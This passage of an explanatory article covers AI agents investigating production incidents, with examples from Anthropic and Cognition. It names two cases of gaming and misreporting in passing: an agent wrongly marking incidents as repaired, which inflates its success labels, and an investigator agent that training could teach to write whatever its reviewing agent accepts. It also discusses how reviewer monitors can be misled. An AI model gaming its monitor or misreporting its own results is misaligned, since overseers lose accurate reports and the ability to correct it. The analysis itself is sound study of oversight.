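Anthropic's account shows how such a mistake could enter the agent's memory. In an example rule, the agent pages an engineer if errors exceed 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release window. Otherwise it writes the event to a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of every investigation. The agent's decision not to page anyone could thus inform later investigations without anyone having checked whether it was right. A daytime engineer could prevent this by reviewing a random sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed.

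Long also questions how much time engineers save by reading an agent's findings. People know from experience which colleagues to trust, and she finds a colleague's short remark much easier to weigh than an agent's "wall of text". Her colleague John Allspaw asks what data the agent discards as unimportant when it assembles a timeline. Both objections matter for Tane's hope that engineers will move from doing the work to judging it. Metaview, a Devin customer, found that triage took engineers 30 to 45 minutes, almost all of it spent gathering data, and that the cause was usually quick to find afterwards. An engineer can judge the agent's answer quickly if the agent has gathered everything relevant, but would have to repeat the search to discover an omission.

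### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

Palcuie has a personal interest in agents succeeding, since he carries a pager and works for a company that sells an agent. He still answers "no" when people ask whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents.

Palcuie's main example is a cache failure. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results from text they have already processed, so they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. When this cache fails, the servers suddenly have far more work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded from this pattern that traffic had grown and the service needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says that writing the correction into the agent's instructions helps with this failure, but that the agent still confuses correlation with cause in others.

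He adds that a new member of the team would immediately believe the capacity explanation. If the agent proposes more servers and a newcomer approves, the company records a human endorsement of the wrong cause, which is bad for training. Someone who has seen the cache fail before would have to correct it.

An agent sometimes finds a cause that an expert would have missed. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 created from the same template. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed a bug report and looked no further. An engineer in a hurry might have rejected the fraud explanation as far-fetched, and training on that feedback would have taught the agent to stop at the error message.

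Palcuie gave this talk in March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then. In Anthropic's later, more favorable account, Claude identifies the root cause within four minutes in the fastest cases, but it doesn't always get it right the first time, and the company's engineers still steer its investigations.

Cognition tries to catch premature diagnoses with its reviewing agent. According to Rachleff and colleagues, the reviewer runs alongside the investigating agent and reads its recent reasoning, tool calls and results. It looks for specific errors, such as treating correlation as causation, dismissing telemetry that contradicts the theory, or confusing the trigger of a failure with the underlying problem. For example, if the investigator blames a release because it came just before an outage, the reviewer should object that the timing is only a lead. The investigator still decides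 what to do next.

A reviewer like this could probably replace an engineer who only types "dig deeper". It doesn't get tired, it checks every case, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that an automated check can be far more reliable than a person clicking through prompts. But a dangerous command is easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis, and the reviewer works mainly from evidence the investigator selected. If neither agent has learned that a failed cache looks like a rise in traffic, the reviewer may accept the capacity argument.

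The reviewer has to read the investigator's reasoning to find flaws in it, so a persuasive argument may mislead the reviewer too. Using a model from a different provider might help, since the two would be less likely to miss the same flaws. Devin Oncall's high benchmark score measures the whole product, so it doesn't show how much the reviewer contributes. If a company rewarded the investigator for satisfying the reviewer, training could also teach it to write whatever the reviewer accepts. For now, the reviewer looks useful for improving a report before an engineer sees it, but its judgments look like a poor choice for final verdicts in training.

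### Losing practice

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that routine incidents give engineers a safe way to learn how their systems behave and fail. If agents handle those incidents, engineers will be less prepared for the hardest ones than they are now, even if the agents always call for help at the right time.

The argument comes from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge. As Kalache summarizes it, automation takes away operators' routine work but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more skill and training than before even though they get less practice. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control and simulation to maintain their skills.

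Aviation follows this advice. A modern turbine engine shuts down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so many pilots never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. US airline captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, which includes an engine failure during takeoff. Kalache cites TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified a propeller problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how little time a wrong diagnosis can leave, but it isn't evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skills.

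Palcuie shares the worry and admits that he hasn't resolved it. Junior engineers would miss the easy incidents in which they learn to act under pressure. Senior engineers might lose their motivation to remove the causes of incidents, which comes partly from not wanting to be paged again. He also suspects that cheaper software will lead companies to write so much more of it that incidents increase, and engineers may then still get plenty of practice.

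A good reply to the argument about practice is that engineers might learn more from handling fewer incidents, at least until there were too few to learn from. Dismissing the same false alarm for the fiftieth time teaches an engineer almost nothing, and someone with five incidents in a shift has no time to find out whether their quick diagnoses were right. If the agent took four of the five, the engineer could investigate the remaining one properly and write the postmortem.

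Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while complex incidents take longer. A company looking at its usual statistics could easily miss the slowdown on complex incidents. Suppose a team has 90 routine incidents that take 30 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take three hours each. The average is 45 minutes. If an agent cuts the routine ones to five minutes and the hard ones start taking five hours, the average falls to about 35 minutes, which the company would probably see as an improvement.

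Kalache gives no measurements to support the prediction, and he has commercial interests on both sides of the dispute. His employer, Rootly, sells AI-assisted incident response and advertises that its customers need fewer engineers on call. Rootly has also partnered with Uptime Labs, the training company that published Long's remarks, on simulated outages in which an engineer directs the response while language models play the chief executive and customer support.

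### Rested judges with harder cases

Fewer pages would change engineers' feedback in two opposite ways. Rested engineers would check more of the agent's work, but they would get more of their verdicts wrong if the cases were harder and they had less practice. The earlier worked example can show how these effects compare. There, the thorough agent was right 20 percentage points more often (D), and the plausible agent convinced unchecking readers 25 points more often (V). If engineers check a share c of the work and reach the wrong verdict in a share e of those checks, the thorough agent keeps its lead as long as

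e < ½ × [1 − V(1 − c) / (Dc)].

| Share of work engineers check | Wrong verdicts they can make before the worse agent leads |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 90% | 43% |

On these invented numbers, engineers who went from checking 60% of the work to checking 80% could make four times as many wrong verdicts and still favor the better agent. This supports Tane's side, provided that rested engineers do check more and that their mistakes favor neither agent. If engineers with little practice mostly err by believing a tidy explanation, as Palcuie expects of newcomers, their checks will protect the company much less than the table suggests.

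A more serious problem is that engineers review only the incidents the agent escalates. Suppose the agent handles 100 incidents. It repairs 70 correctly, pages someone for 20 that it detects it cannot fix, and wrongly marks the other 10 as repaired. Engineers give feedback on the 20 but not on the 10, which are the ones the agent most needs to learn from. If the company counts all 80 incidents the agent closed as successes, one in eight of those labels is wrong.

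The agent would also have fewer human examples to learn from. Cognition's *Devin Auto-Triage*, which describes a related product, says Devin learns how a team handles bugs so it can assign the right owner. Once the agent handles most bugs, it will increasingly learn from its own past decisions.

A company could address both the lack of practice and the missing feedback by having engineers investigate the causes of a random sample of routine incidents during working hours. The agent could restore service, but engineers would see its diagnosis only after writing their own, which would give the company an independent check on the agent. Kiro's agent handles 250 investigations a month, so a 5% sample would be about a dozen, or one or two for each engineer in a team of eight.

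Companies also have to keep bad conclusions out of the records agents learn from. At Anthropic, Palcuie says, Claude drafts postmortems and marks uncertain claims for a person to resolve, and nobody treats the document as official until those marks are gone. This process misses errors Claude doesn't mark, so he also asks colleagues not to share drafts they haven't reviewed.

### Observations that would settle the disagreements

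Both camps agree that agents are useful for investigating incidents and that people should remain available for unusual failures. They disagree mostly about facts that companies could measure.

| Disagreement | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Does the agent call for help in time? | How long it worked on each serious incident before telling anyone, and whether its changes made things worse |
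| Should it be allowed to make repairs? | Recovery times, relapses and new damage when similar incidents go at random to read-only agents and to agents that can act |
| Can a reviewing agent replace a person? | Wrong diagnoses that remain after review by the agent alone, by a rested engineer alone and by both |
| Do engineers lose skill? | Their speed and accuracy on unfamiliar simulated faults, before the change and a year later, compared with teams that still answer their own alerts |
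| Do fewer pages improve feedback? | The share of engineers' verdicts that an audit confirms, alongside the number of times each engineer was woken |

Asking engineers whether the agent helps would not be enough. Long recommends running a pilot and then asking engineers for their honest opinion, which is a good way to learn whether they find the tool annoying. But Allspaw cites a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may be gone, but engineers could still misjudge how much time or accuracy they have gained.

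Hard incidents are also too rare for most companies to study alone. A team with ten a year could not reliably tell a real decline in skill from a run of bad luck. Simulated faults would give it more cases, and engineers' verdicts would be easy to score because the causes are known. Vendors could study real incidents much sooner than any one customer could. Rachleff and colleagues say that Devin Oncall handles thousands of production alerts every day, so Cognition could count how many of the underlying faults returned after the agent closed the incident.
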